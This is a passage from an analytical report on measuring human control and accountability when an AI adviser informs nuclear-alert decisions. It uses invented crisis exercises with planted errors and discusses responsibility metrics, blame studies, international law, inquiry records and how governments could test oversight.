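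Suppose the invented leader decides every crisis by tossing a coin. Her orders have nothing to do with the recommendations, so H(X|Y) equals H(X) and her share is 100%, even though she has exercised no judgement. The formula counts any variation in her orders that the recommendations don't explain as her contribution, including variation caused by mistakes, fatigue and misread screens.

If she did the opposite of what the adviser recommended every time, her override rate would be 100% but her share would be zero, because the adviser would still be determining what she did and her orders would be perfectly predictable.

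Independent agreement is a more serious problem. Suppose a leader reads the radar reports, reaches her own conclusion before seeing the recommendation, and agrees with the adviser in all 40 exercises. Her share is zero, the same as that of a leader who approves recommendations unread. Removing her would change none of the orders, so Douer and Meyer can defend zero as her *unique* contribution, but removing the adviser would change none of them either. The formula assigns all of the overlap between the two to the adviser, although it belongs to neither in particular.

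The organisers can partly correct for this by running the adviser in every exercise but hiding its output in 20 of them. In those 20 invented exercises, the orders match the hidden recommendation 11 times. If the adviser recommends ten alerts and the leader orders five, the formula gives a human share of 99%. The adviser can't have influenced these orders, so the remaining 1% is coincidental agreement. The fall from 99% to 61% when the leader sees the output is therefore a better estimate of the adviser's effect. The leader who always agrees independently would score zero in both sets, and the lack of any fall would show that the adviser had not changed her orders.

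The share also depends on which cases come up. A leader who would catch every AI error scores zero in a run of exercises that contains no errors, because she accepts all of the AI's advice. On a night when the duty officer correctly dismisses every signal, the share is undefined, because H(X) is zero and the formula divides by it.

### Later versions and rivals

A share based on entropy needs many cases, so it can't describe one past decision, which is what an inquiry after a real alert would examine. To address this, Douer and Meyer (2023) added two measures for single events to the model in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*.

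The first compares three estimates of the probability that a threat is real: one based on the system's information alone, one based on the person's alone, and one that correctly combines both. The closer the combined estimate is to the person's, the larger the person's share of the information. If the two separate estimates are identical, the person's share is 50%, so a leader who independently agrees with her adviser no longer scores zero.

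The second measure rates how reasonable the chosen action was, given the combined estimate and the value of each possible outcome. An action with the highest expected value scores 1, and a much worse one scores close to 0.

In the example, real signals make up 20% of cases and the system reports a signal. From the system's report alone, the chance that the signal is real is 72%. From the person's own observation alone, it is 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The person's share of the information is 79%, and rejecting the signal scores 1 for reasonableness, although the signal turns out to be real. The score is based on what the person knew, which is fairer than judging the decision by its result.

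The new measures only partly solve the problem of a leader who decides by coin toss. If the coin lands on the reasonable order, she gets a full score for that decision, and only a series of decisions would show that she was guessing. The information measure doesn't help, because it is based on what a rational person would conclude from the evidence, so it credits her for reports she ignored.

The reasonableness score also depends on the units the assessor chooses for the payoffs. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the second-best action scores 78%. Dividing every payoff by ten would raise that score to about 98% without changing the ranking of the actions. The consequences of a nuclear alert have no natural unit, unlike the losses of a bank or a cheese factory, which can be measured in money.

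*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticizes Douer and Meyer's model for dividing responsibility between one human and one automated system, and offers a metric that treats all agents alike. But that metric describes agents moving around one another in space, such as vehicles, so it doesn't fit a decision made on advice.

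Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to methods that blame whoever contributed most to an outcome. They discuss other methods, but the objection would also apply to using the human share to assign blame. Their own measure subtracts the probability of a bad outcome when people decide alone from the probability when people and AI decide together, and counts any increase against the decision to use AI. They then reduce the figure to allow for savings in the cost of deciding. If invented officials gave wrong orders in 10% of crises without the adviser and in 14% with it, the increase would be four percentage points. If they gave wrong orders in 8% with it, the measure would be zero. The organisers would have to leave out the errors they planted, because the adviser did not make them. Unlike the human share, this comparison shows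 whether the adviser does harm, but it doesn't indicate whether the leader understood or controlled anything.

### When a larger share means worse decisions

The invented exercises show that the human share of a decision is only loosely connected to the decision's quality. The table compares the two groups of officials from the override test with some extreme ways of deciding. The planted errors and the overrides are assumed to divide equally between alerts and holds, and accepting a planted error or rejecting sound advice counts as a wrong order.

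| How the officials decide | Overrides in 40 | Human share | Wrong orders in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| First group | 6 | 61% | 8 |
| Second group | 6 | 61% | 14 |
| Toss a coin | About 20 | About 100% | About 20 |
| Reject every recommendation | 40 | 0% | 30 |
| Catch every planted error and reject nothing else | 10 | 81% | 0 |

The two groups have the same share, but the first does better than the adviser alone and the second does worse. The perfect judges have a share of 81% only because a quarter of the recommendations are wrong. If the adviser made one error in 100, officials who caught every error and rejected nothing else would have a share of 8%.

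A minimum share would therefore penalise good decisions when the adviser is good. Suppose a government required a share of at least 50%. If alerts and holds were equally common, its leader would have to override about 11% of recommendations. If only 1% of recommendations were wrong, at least ten of every 11 overrides would reject good advice, and about 10% of her orders would be wrong, compared with 1% if she always followed the adviser. The weak judges in Douer and Meyer's first experiment also overrode good advice too often, though to a lesser degree, even though no rule required it.

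Douer and Meyer accept that keeping people more involved may reduce a system's performance, and they leave regulators and designers to weigh that trade-off case by case. But more human involvement doesn't always reduce performance. In the same experiment, the strong judges with the strong system had a measured share of 60% and a combined sensitivity of 2.6, compared with 2.3 for either alone. They improved on the system because they had good evidence that it lacked. In a crisis, a leader who has spoken to the other capital that morning may also have such evidence, unlike one who has only the AI's advice. Governments can help by giving leaders independent sources.

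The trade-off also assumes that somebody can tell who the better judge is. With enough test cases, the organisers can establish this for deciding whether a radar track is a missile, and a duty officer who is much less accurate than the system may do best to defer to it. But officials may never agree on whether alerting nuclear forces in response was wise, so no test can show that the adviser is twice as good as the leader at that choice. A government therefore can't use the system's accuracy to justify a small human share in that decision.

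## Establishing who answers for the decision

A head of government who contributed little to a decision may still have to answer for all of it. The human share measures causal responsibility, which is a person's actual contribution to an outcome. It doesn't measure role responsibility, which is the set of duties that come with a position. A defence minister answers for a fire in an arms depot even if he did nothing to cause it. An engineer who adjusted an AI adviser's settings may have contributed a great deal to a nuclear alert but have no duty to explain it. To test accountability, an assessor has to identify who influenced the decision and who has a duty to answer for it, then check whether they are the same people.

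### What answering for a decision requires

A person can answer for a decision only if they could have foreseen its effects and acted otherwise, and if somebody can call on them to explain it. The first two requirements resemble the epistemic and causal conditions for moral responsibility that *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies to people who oversee AI. The third requires a parliament, court or inquiry with the power to summon the person, and consequences for a poor explanation, such as loss of office.

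Feeling responsible is not enough to establish that a person answers for a decision. In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 people watched ten videos of a delivery drone running into trouble and had up to seven seconds each time to pick an action. A simulated AI blocked actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. People with a single choice felt less responsible for a crash, while those with two, four or six did not differ significantly. But in the final flight, just before the questionnaire, every action led to a crash, so the participants with several choices felt more responsible even though they could not have saved that drone.

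In the invented crisis, a screen that offers only "alert" and "hold" may therefore be enough to make the head of government feel responsible, even if it omits the option she needed. The participants were members of the public and the drone crash was fictional, but the result is a reason not to treat a leader's sense of responsibility as evidence of control.

### Tracing a false alert back to people

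Suppose the AI adviser mistakes a false alarm for an attack, the head of government orders an alert, and the neighbour alerts its own forces in response. The tracing condition is met only if somebody in the chain both understood the adviser and accepted that they would answer for it.

The head of government knows that others will hold her responsible. She probably doesn't understand the adviser, and she can't learn much about it in the 11 minutes she has to deliberate. She may still be responsible because of something she did earlier. A drunk driver answers for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he could no longer steer when it happened. Similarly, a leader who approved the adviser in a calm period, after seeing its test results, answers for relying on it in a crisis. This argument fails if her predecessor approved it and nobody ever asked her whether to keep it. An assessor should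 look for a dated decision by the current leader to keep the adviser, made after she saw how often it errs and how often her staff notice.

The staff who sign off the adviser's assessment as fit to put before the leader have a better chance to act otherwise, because they have about 7 minutes to check it and can telephone a radar crew. In the invented exercises, the log contains the name of the person who signed off the assessment in 34 of the 40 runs with the adviser. In the other six, an inquiry could not tell from the log whom to question. These six runs are a separate count from the six recommendations that the leader overrode.

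Even 34 may be too high. If 9 of the names belong to a shift supervisor who left her account open on the console, an inquiry would find the right person in only 25 runs. The pattern of missing signatures also matters. If four or more of the six unsigned assessments contained planted errors, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the assessor should ask whether officers avoid signing assessments they doubt. Officers who did sign should be able to explain what the assessment was based on and what would have happened if they had refused to sign.

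Some of the most influential choices are made long before a crisis. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) uses the term "integrators" for the project managers, engineers, lawyers and interface designers who fit an AI system into a government's existing procedures. Developers often know little about war or politics, and the leaders who use the system often know little about AI, so integrators have to understand both. In the invented government, an integrator might have decided that two radar tracks are enough to justify the word "attack", or that the screen should show only two options.

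Müller and colleagues illustrate what happens without integrators with the Signal group in which senior American officials discussed an impending operation in Yemen. One official's phone had stored a wrong number after an automatic suggestion, so a journalist could read the whole discussion. The encryption worked, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the app suited the way officials were using it.

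Integrators may understand the AI adviser best, but they may not expect to answer for a nuclear alert, and they may lack the power to prevent one. Müller and colleagues point out that the leaders who use such a system outrank the integrators, can overrule them, and can dismiss those who work as outside consultants. Integrators who fear this may keep quiet about faults. The paper's argument is conceptual, so it can't show how often that happens. An assessor can still ask what objections the integrators raised and who overruled them, because whoever did so should have to answer for it.

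There may be no one who meets the whole tracing condition. For example, the leader may accept responsibility without understanding the adviser, and the integrator who understands it may not accept responsibility. The two don't meet the condition together, because the leader could not have foreseen the error and the integrator doesn't expect to explain it. As with the other criteria, different people can meet the condition at different steps of the decision chain, as long as one person at each critical step has both the understanding and the duty to answer.

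### How much the supplier controls

Some of the people who influence the adviser don't work for the government. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue that a state can keep a person in the loop and still lose control of its decisions to a supplier. They define "decision sovereignty" to include control over which model handles a task, when it changes, what it refuses to do, what the logs contain, and who approves an action. Their main example is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. After the two disagreed over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon reportedly treated the company as a supply-chain risk.

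A supplier can restrict uses, update the model, withdraw it, or withhold the information that officials need to reconstruct an answer. Wei and Shu stress that none of this requires bad intent. For accountability, unannounced updates are the most serious problem. A refusal is usually visible, and officials can answer for having relied on a company that might refuse. But officials who tested the adviser in March can't foresee what a version installed in June will do, especially if nobody told them it had changed. The government can insist on freezing the version, but this also preserves known faults, so somebody has to answer for delaying each repair.

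Wei and Shu propose treating models as replaceable parts within a state-owned system that handles routing, logs and approvals. They base the proposal on their own proprietary method, parts of which they withhold, and report no tests. Each replacement would also require retesting the staff's understanding.

Suppliers' limits can also protect human control. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 American adults in which 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. A company that refuses to let its model fire weapons by itself enforces that view. The state remains responsible when a supplier publishes its limits, because the state can choose another supplier or do without. A contract could make the supplier answerable too by requiring it to announce every change, preserve each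 version used in a crisis, and send staff to testify. These terms matter most when the supplier is foreign and the national parliament cannot summon its engineers.

### Scapegoats and excuses

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the term to the Chernobyl accident, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and the death of a pedestrian struck by a self-driving Uber test car in 2018. In the Air France case, Elish argued, the autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification recognised, so only the pilot was left to blame. In the Uber case, Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. She was at fault because she had been streaming a television programme on her phone, but she had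 not designed a test that depended on one person staying alert.

The duty officer in the invented crisis is more likely to become a scapegoat than the head of government, who may be able to influence what an inquiry examines. The assessor can test for this by asking two panels to review the same false alert. One panel receives the records from the recommendation onwards, and the other also receives the adviser's settings, the integrators' objections and the supplier's updates. If the second panel blames the duty officer much less, an inquiry that used only the shorter record would probably treat him unfairly.

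A leader may reasonably carry more blame than her contribution warrants. Voters can remove her but not an integrator, and if she expects to answer for everything, she has a reason to test the AI adviser. This argument holds only if she could have had it tested. Even then, her resignation may end an inquiry before it reaches the people who configured the adviser.

The opposite danger is that people use the AI as an excuse. In March 2026, an apparent American strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, reports speculation that Claude Gov, Anthropic's model for defence work, might bear some of the blame. Governments have also excused errors without AI. The United States called a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan a "tragic incident", and a 2021 strike that killed ten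 civilians there a "tragic mistake". Discussing the school strike, the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, argues that accountability gaps vary in size and that AI can create one even if it only suggests targets. Pessimists cited by the Australian Army Research Centre worry that soldiers who can blame a machine will take less care.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes placing responsibility entirely on the people who configure an AI system. This would prevent anyone from blaming the software, but in the invented government it could make those people the new scapegoats while the leader who overruled them escaped blame.

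### How people divide blame between humans and AI

Experiments on blame suggest that the public might not readily accept the AI as an excuse. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 people read about a bank team that had mishandled loans, for instance by discriminating against applicants. Participants rated a human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the human's teammate was an AI instead of another person, although nothing in the scenarios indicated that the human was more at fault. The effect held even when participants imagined being that human, and it apparently arose because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The researchers did not preregister the studies, and all four involved bank loans.

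People blame an AI more when it both chooses how to do something and does it. In a scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), a user told an AI to make money and it hacked bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78 out of 100 and the user's at 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user's rating was 87 and the AI's was 47. Adding the AI's developer to the story reduced the causal role participants assigned to the user, but not the one they assigned to the AI. A head of government who accepts an AI's recommendation falls between these cases, because the AI suggests the means but she gives the order.

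*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that people who judged a decision-maker for following advice shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI adviser than to a human one. The difference was 2 to 3 points and explained less than 1% of the variation. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested the fear that the public would punish judges who depart from an algorithm's advice, which might push judges to follow it. Their two preregistered experiments, on three representative American samples, found no support for the blame patterns they had expected, whether or not the judge agreed with the algorithm.

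If these results carried over to a crisis, "the AI recommended it" would be a slightly weaker excuse than "my generals recommended it". But the participants were reading about banks, courts and everyday selfishness, not a war in which they might themselves be targets. Other evidence is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites research finding that people blamed automated drivers less than human ones, and research finding the opposite. It also cites a study based on real AI failures, in which a moral violation led participants to see more wrongdoing by the AI, but not by the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Blaming only the AI gives the people who build and use it no reason to behave differently.

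### The law when the warning was false

The legal question is sharpest if the invented crisis escalates and the head of government orders a strike in response to missiles that don't exist. An alert alone is not a use of force, though the neighbour might call it an unlawful threat. International law permits force in self-defence against an armed attack if nothing milder would stop the attack (necessity) and the force is no greater than stopping it requires (proportionality).

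Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake excuses the state. Article 51 of the UN Charter protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which, read strictly, excludes self-defence against an attack that never happened. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be legally responsible for a mistake of fact, and several states, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. The lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively concluded that the law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake when a state had to react with no time to deliberate.

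*Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* argues from state practice that a state can breach the ban on force without intending to, although most commentators require intent. This dispute matters most for weapons that fire by themselves. A leader who orders a strike on mistaken AI advice intends the strike and is wrong only about the facts. According to the International Law Blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026), AI can make it difficult or even impossible to establish a mental state. When a person gives the order, an inquiry can at least ask her why.

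An AI warning makes it harder to judge whether a mistake was reasonable. Lawyers who accept reasonable mistake as an excuse would judge it by the information available at the time. A leader whose screen shows "attack in progress" may reasonably believe it, even though her government acted unreasonably by giving her a barely tested system. The state could then owe the neighbour reparations although the leader did nothing wrong. Reparations would settle the legal claim but would not satisfy the tracing condition, because no individual would have to answer for the error.

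The results of the invented exercises would be evidence in such a case. If officials caught only 4 of 10 planted errors and the government changed nothing, it would struggle to defend its reliance on the adviser. Governments would therefore have an incentive not to run exercises, unless the law treats a failure to test as unreasonable in itself. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, recommend giving Danish commanders enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the "reasonable commander" standard, which judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the same information. Heads of government need this information about their AI advisers at least as much.

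Similarly, if the law forgives mistakes more readily when there is no time to think, it rewards governments that leave themselves no time. States already cannot plead an unforeseeable event if their own conduct brought it about. It would make sense to also bar a state from pleading haste if its own plans created the deadline.

### The records an inquiry would need

An inquiry would need records made during the crisis, because later accounts are unreliable. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends using automatic records of what an AI system did rather than the system's own explanations, which it describes as invented after the fact. Müller and colleagues add that off-the-shelf language models come with almost no documentation, so integrators may have to build the logging themselves.

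| Record | What an inquiry could establish | How the record can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, settings and standing instructions | Whether officials had tested the adviser they used | The supplier updated the model without notice |
| All inputs, including excluded data | What the adviser could have detected | The log contains only what appeared on the screen |
| Options generated and discarded | Whether the leader saw a full list | The log starts with the final list |
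| Who accepted each step, and when | Whom to question | Staff share accounts or add names afterwards |
| The leader's reasons, in her own words | Which evidence she relied on | She gives her reasons after learning the outcome |

With the version, settings and inputs preserved in these records, an inquiry could run the same crisis through the AI adviser a hundred times, then repeat the runs without the data from one doubtful satellite and see how often the recommendation changes. It can't test a human adviser this way, because that person already knows how the crisis ended.

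Recording the leader's reasons takes some of her 11 minutes, although a sentence dictated with the order might be enough. Officials who know an inquiry could use the recording may also hide their doubts, or protect themselves by voicing doubts they don't have. Most of Kennedy's advisers did not know he was taping them in 1962, so those tapes are more candid than an official log is likely to be.

### Secrecy and answering afterwards

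Records are useful for accountability only if someone outside the government can read them. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) discusses what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box", in which government secrecy surrounds AI systems that are already opaque.

Some secrecy is justified, because a rival who knew which signals trigger a false alarm could cause one. But a committee of legislators with security clearance could see the test results and the number of unsigned assessments without publishing them. The government would still choose what to show the committee, so an independent auditor should hold a sealed copy of the logs from the moment the system creates them. The committee would also need its own technical staff, and contracts that prevent the supplier from claiming commercial confidentiality.

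Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war shows that somebody can answer for a decision of this scale, but that it can take years. The inquiry began in 2009 and reported in 2016, 13 years after the invasion. Its members read secret papers, questioned the former prime minister Tony Blair in public, and concluded that the government had presented intelligence about Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty. They could be confident about this partly because nobody had found the weapons.

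An inquiry cannot settle every question about a decision. Müller and colleagues point out that nobody can know what would have happened without a decision to go to war. If the hypothetical leader orders an alert and no missile lands, she can say that the alert deterred an attack. An inquiry could establish whether missiles were in the air, what she asked and who reassured her, but it could not prove her wrong about deterrence.

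After a nuclear war there might be no parliament or court left to hold an inquiry. *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), a conference paper on AI in decisions to go to war, calls it ethically unacceptable for lethal violence to occur without anyone to blame for wrongdoing. But blame would do little good by then, so accountability for the worst outcome has to come beforehand. The leader, the integrators and the supplier could answer to the legislative committee each year for the results of the exercises, while they can still be replaced.

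The public or its representatives can also demand an explanation after a false alarm or mistaken alert that does not lead to war, provided that they hear about it. The Soviet authorities kept the false alarm of 1983 secret, and it became widely known only in the 1990s. By then the Soviet Union, whose officials had approved the satellite system, no longer existed.

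## Reaching a verdict from the separate tests

An inquiry after a false alarm can take years, but a government has to decide beforehand whether its AI adviser leaves people in control. The assessor must turn the figures from the separate tests into one recommendation.

### The invented case in one table

Before the exercises begin, the government should set a floor for each criterion, meaning the lowest result it will accept. Otherwise it can set the floors afterwards to match whatever its officials achieved.

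NATO researchers have worked out the form of such minimums but not the numbers. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, describe six dimensions of human control: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict it. They stress that these are matters of degree, yet they write sample requirements that a system "shall" provide each one, with bracketed placeholders such as "[sufficient time]" for each project to replace with something measurable. Accountability is not among the six, so an assessor has to add it.

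In the table, the invented government has filled in the brackets.

| Measure | Result | Uncertainty (95% interval unless stated) | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding: staff predict the adviser's recommendation | 13 of 20 | 41% to 85% | 15 of 20 |
| Time: minutes left to deliberate | 11, against 12 without the adviser | 6 to 14 in single exercises, if checks take 4 to 12 minutes | 12 |
| Intervention: planted errors caught | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% | 8 of 10 |
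| Accountability: acceptances logged with a name | 34 of 40 | 70% to 94%; lower if officers share accounts | 40 of 40 |
| Counterfactual influence: share of exercises ending in an alert | 50%, against 25% without the adviser | Difference of 0 to 50 points | None |
| Human share | 61% | 32% to 88% | None |

The last two measures have no floor because neither a high nor a low value is good in itself.

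The officials missed six of the ten planted errors, had a minute less to think than they would have had without the adviser, and predicted its advice no better than a lucky guesser could have. A minister who saw only the 61% human share could easily feel reassured and conclude that the head of government contributes more to the orders than the adviser does.

Some of the shortfalls are more certain than others. The interval for planted errors ends at 74%, so the officials clearly miss the 80% floor. The interval for predictions includes the 75% floor, so the test has not shown whether the staff understand the adviser well enough. The assessor therefore needs three possible verdicts for each criterion: met, missed and not shown. The time result is a near miss, since the lost minute is small compared with the differences between exercises, and the missing names are the easiest failure to fix.

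### Floors or a weighted score

The simplest rule requires the officials to meet the minimum standard on every test. The argument for it is that each criterion is worth little without the others. Careful record-keeping doesn't make up for a leader who has an hour to think but doesn't understand the advice, and so may reject the wrong parts of it, or for an officer who spots an error but can't stop the warning.

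One argument for a weighted score is that strength on one criterion can partly make up for weakness on another. A leader with twice as much time, for example, can ask about things she doesn't understand. A score can also rank two advisers that each fall short on some criterion. When the tests are small, luck can also decide whether officials meet a floor. If the floor is 8 out of 10, officials who catch 80% of errors on average would miss it about a third of the time, while officials who catch only 60% would meet it about one time in six. An arrangement with a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests would pass all four only 66% of the time.

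A combined score depends on the weight given to each criterion, and officials who already want the adviser are likely to favour weights that let it pass. Suppose the invented government weights the four criteria equally and scores each from 0 to 100: 65 for understanding, 92 for time (11 minutes out of 12), 40 for intervention and 85 for accountability. The average is 70.5, which passes if the pass mark is 70. If the government counts intervention twice, the average falls to 64.4 and the same adviser fails.

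Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, suggests combining the two rules by first excluding any use of AI that fails minimum conditions, then comparing the rest on several criteria. The paper is conceptual, reports no tests and is mainly about rights, but the order suits AI advisers too. The assessor should reject an adviser that fails a minimum condition, however well it scores on other criteria. If an adviser's result is "not shown", the assessor should run a larger test before ranking it. The assessor should apply the rule separately to each critical step of the decision chain, because people may control the warning step well but the list of options badly.

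### Better decisions with less control

Officials without an AI adviser make mistakes too, and testers who ignore this when reaching a verdict can recommend something worse. Suppose half the scenarios in each set of invented exercises are real attacks. Without the adviser, the officials fail to alert in 6 of 10 real attacks and wrongly alert in 1 of 10 false alarms. If the planted errors and the overrides divide evenly between alerts and holds, officials with the adviser fail to alert in 4 of 20 real attacks and wrongly alert in 4 of 20 false alarms. Wrong orders fall from 35% to 20%, even though the organisers deliberately made a quarter of the advice wrong. The interval for this 15-point improvement runs from about −9 to 39 points, so the improvement may be due to chance.

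Whether the adviser is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 20 exercises without the adviser, there are 6 missed attacks and 1 wrong alert, and in 20 with it, there are on average 2 of each. If a wrong alert does *k* times as much harm as a missed attack, the total harm is 6 + *k* without the adviser and 2 + 2*k* with it, so the adviser reduces harm only if *k* is less than 4. A government that thinks a wrong alert could start a war may well put *k* above 4.

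Research on other tasks suggests that AI usually improves people's average performance. In the newest meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), people with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation on average across 1,955 comparisons. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied enormously between studies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled more than 100 experiments, found that combinations gained where people were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better.

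A good average can also hide very bad results in the cases where the AI is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them incorrect readings of mammograms. More experienced radiologists' accuracy also fell, though by less. Even if an AI adviser improves most decisions, a leader may therefore do worse with it than without it when it mistakes a false alarm for an attack. The planted errors test how leaders decide in such cases.

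Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In handover, people take over when the system fails. In error detection, they notice bad output and decide whether to override it. In synergy, people and AI together do better than either alone.

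The invented officials seem to achieve synergy while doing badly at error detection. They gave wrong orders in 20% of exercises with the adviser and 35% without it, while following the adviser blindly would have produced 25%. But blind acceptance would have produced that 25% only because the organisers planted ten errors. On the 30 sound recommendations, it would have produced no wrong orders, and the officials produced two. With a more accurate adviser, the apparent synergy would vanish even if the officials behaved the same way.

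The assessor has to state whether a verdict is about the adviser's usefulness or about officials' control over it. A finding that officials gave fewer wrong orders with the adviser, possibly by chance, bears on its usefulness, while a finding that they caught four of its ten errors bears on their control. Usefulness is a stronger reason to accept weak control when the adviser sorts radar tracks than when it recommends an alert, because only the sorting has answers that anyone can check.

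### Who could run the tests

A government's own inspectors have the best access, but they may lack the skills. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87% of whom had experience in the US government. About three-quarters rated testing and evaluation as effective against catastrophic AI risks, more than any other safeguard. Yet many wrote that the government has no independent capacity to test AI systems and relies on what companies tell it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, supported the survey. The survey records opinions rather than inspections of any system, though the opinions come from people who would have to use the test results.

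Inspectors who lack the skills may fall back on checklists. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes ways to test compliance with the European Union's AI Act, ranging from checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that the invented government has a procedure for refusing advice. Someone with expertise in studies with human participants has to run exercises to learn that its officials miss six errors in ten. It is also unclear how often to repeat such tests.

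A legislature can't run crisis exercises itself, but it can require them and approve the floors in advance. That would stop a ministry from lowering a floor after seeing the results. Opposition members have the strongest reason to doubt the ministry's figures, so a summary they accept will convince more people than one the ministry certifies alone.

Allies also have a stake, because an alert by one member of an alliance may endanger the others. They could write some of the planted errors so that the adviser's owners couldn't predict them. In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) propose that like-minded states develop common standards for testing AI, including "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But they note that non-proliferation duties restrict what nuclear-armed states can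 share. They expect procedures for auditing the data behind nuclear systems to stay within each state, or at most between close partners such as Britain and the United States, which have had a nuclear cooperation agreement since 1958.

Rivals are the hardest to convince, because AI need not change a weapon system's outward appearance, and outsiders would find it even harder to tell how far it influenced a decision. Su and colleagues conclude that the access needed for verification is "practically impossible", even when states cooperate. They see a partial model in a nuclear disarmament verification partnership that the United States launched in 2014, which includes 30 countries and the European Union despite barriers to sharing information. They suggest that states could exchange their evaluation results in the longer term.

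A rival shown the results would rightly suspect that it was seeing only the good ones, so the methods may be more useful to share than the figures. If the invented neighbour received a description of how the organisers plant errors and count catches, it could run the same test on its own officers without having to trust the reported results. That would make both sides safer, since each is exposed to the other's false alarms. In the Tkeshelashvili survey, 42 respondents, mostly defence and weapons experts, chose to answer the nuclear questions. Of these, 72% supported confidence-building measures specific to AI, though such support is far from agreement on what the measures would contain.

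### Good figures without good control

Goodhart's law applies to every test, not only the count of planted errors. The table lists some shortcuts and the figures that would reveal them.

| Shortcut | Figure that improves | Figure that gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Staff skip the check of the adviser's assessment | Minutes left to deliberate | Planted errors caught |
| The leader rejects more advice of every kind | Planted errors caught | Sound recommendations rejected |
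| The leader overrides at random | Human share | Wrong orders |
| Officers sign without reading | Acceptances logged | Accuracy of what the officers can explain afterwards |
| Organisers plant obvious errors | Planted errors caught | None |

The last shortcut is for examiners to write errors that are easy to catch, since they may want the project to succeed as much as the staff do. Outsiders can counter this by writing a few of the errors and comparing catch rates. If staff catch nine of ten errors written by their own ministry and three of ten written by outsiders, the ministry's errors are probably too easy.

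Staff may also look careful, and believe they are, without overseeing the AI effectively. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI on programming tasks, measures three kinds of oversight separately. Perceived oversight is how thorough and confident people say they were, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to find evidence beyond the AI's first output, and effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a planted defect. An officer who telephones the radar crew in every exercise, as the procedure requires, but doesn't listen to the answer will score well on behavioural oversight and fail on effective oversight.

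Many leaders won't take part in the tests. In the invented exercises, officials play the head of government, so every figure in the summary table describes a stand-in. The real leader may be more cautious or more impatient, and may know less about the AI adviser. Even an hour of testing with her would be useful. If she missed all three of three planted errors, the assessor could be fairly sure that she falls short, since a leader who catches 80% of errors would miss all three less than once in 100 tries. Catching all three would be weaker evidence that she is good enough, because a leader who catches only 40% would do so about one time in 16. The report should say whether she took part, and the government should repeat the session after an election.

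An exercise also differs from a crisis, when officials are frightened and tired and don't expect planted errors. They may catch fewer mistakes in a crisis, although real danger could also make them more careful. On balance, a poor result in an exercise deserves more weight than a good one, because the officials failed even though they expected a test.

### What to recommend when a criterion fails

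Before choosing a remedy, the assessor needs to know why the officials failed. Gaube and colleagues list five conditions for successful oversight. People must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also be able to act, which includes having the authority and the willingness, and a workable intervention must exist. Gaube and colleagues applied their template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. They have not tested whether the template reduces harm.

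The list helps sort the six errors that the invented officials missed. In three cases, someone on the call had private doubts. Suppose that in two others nobody phoned the radar crew that had the contradicting report, and that in the last the report was on the screen but the staff misread it. Better explanations from the adviser might have helped with that last error. For the first three, the leader would do more good by asking everyone for their doubts before giving her own view.

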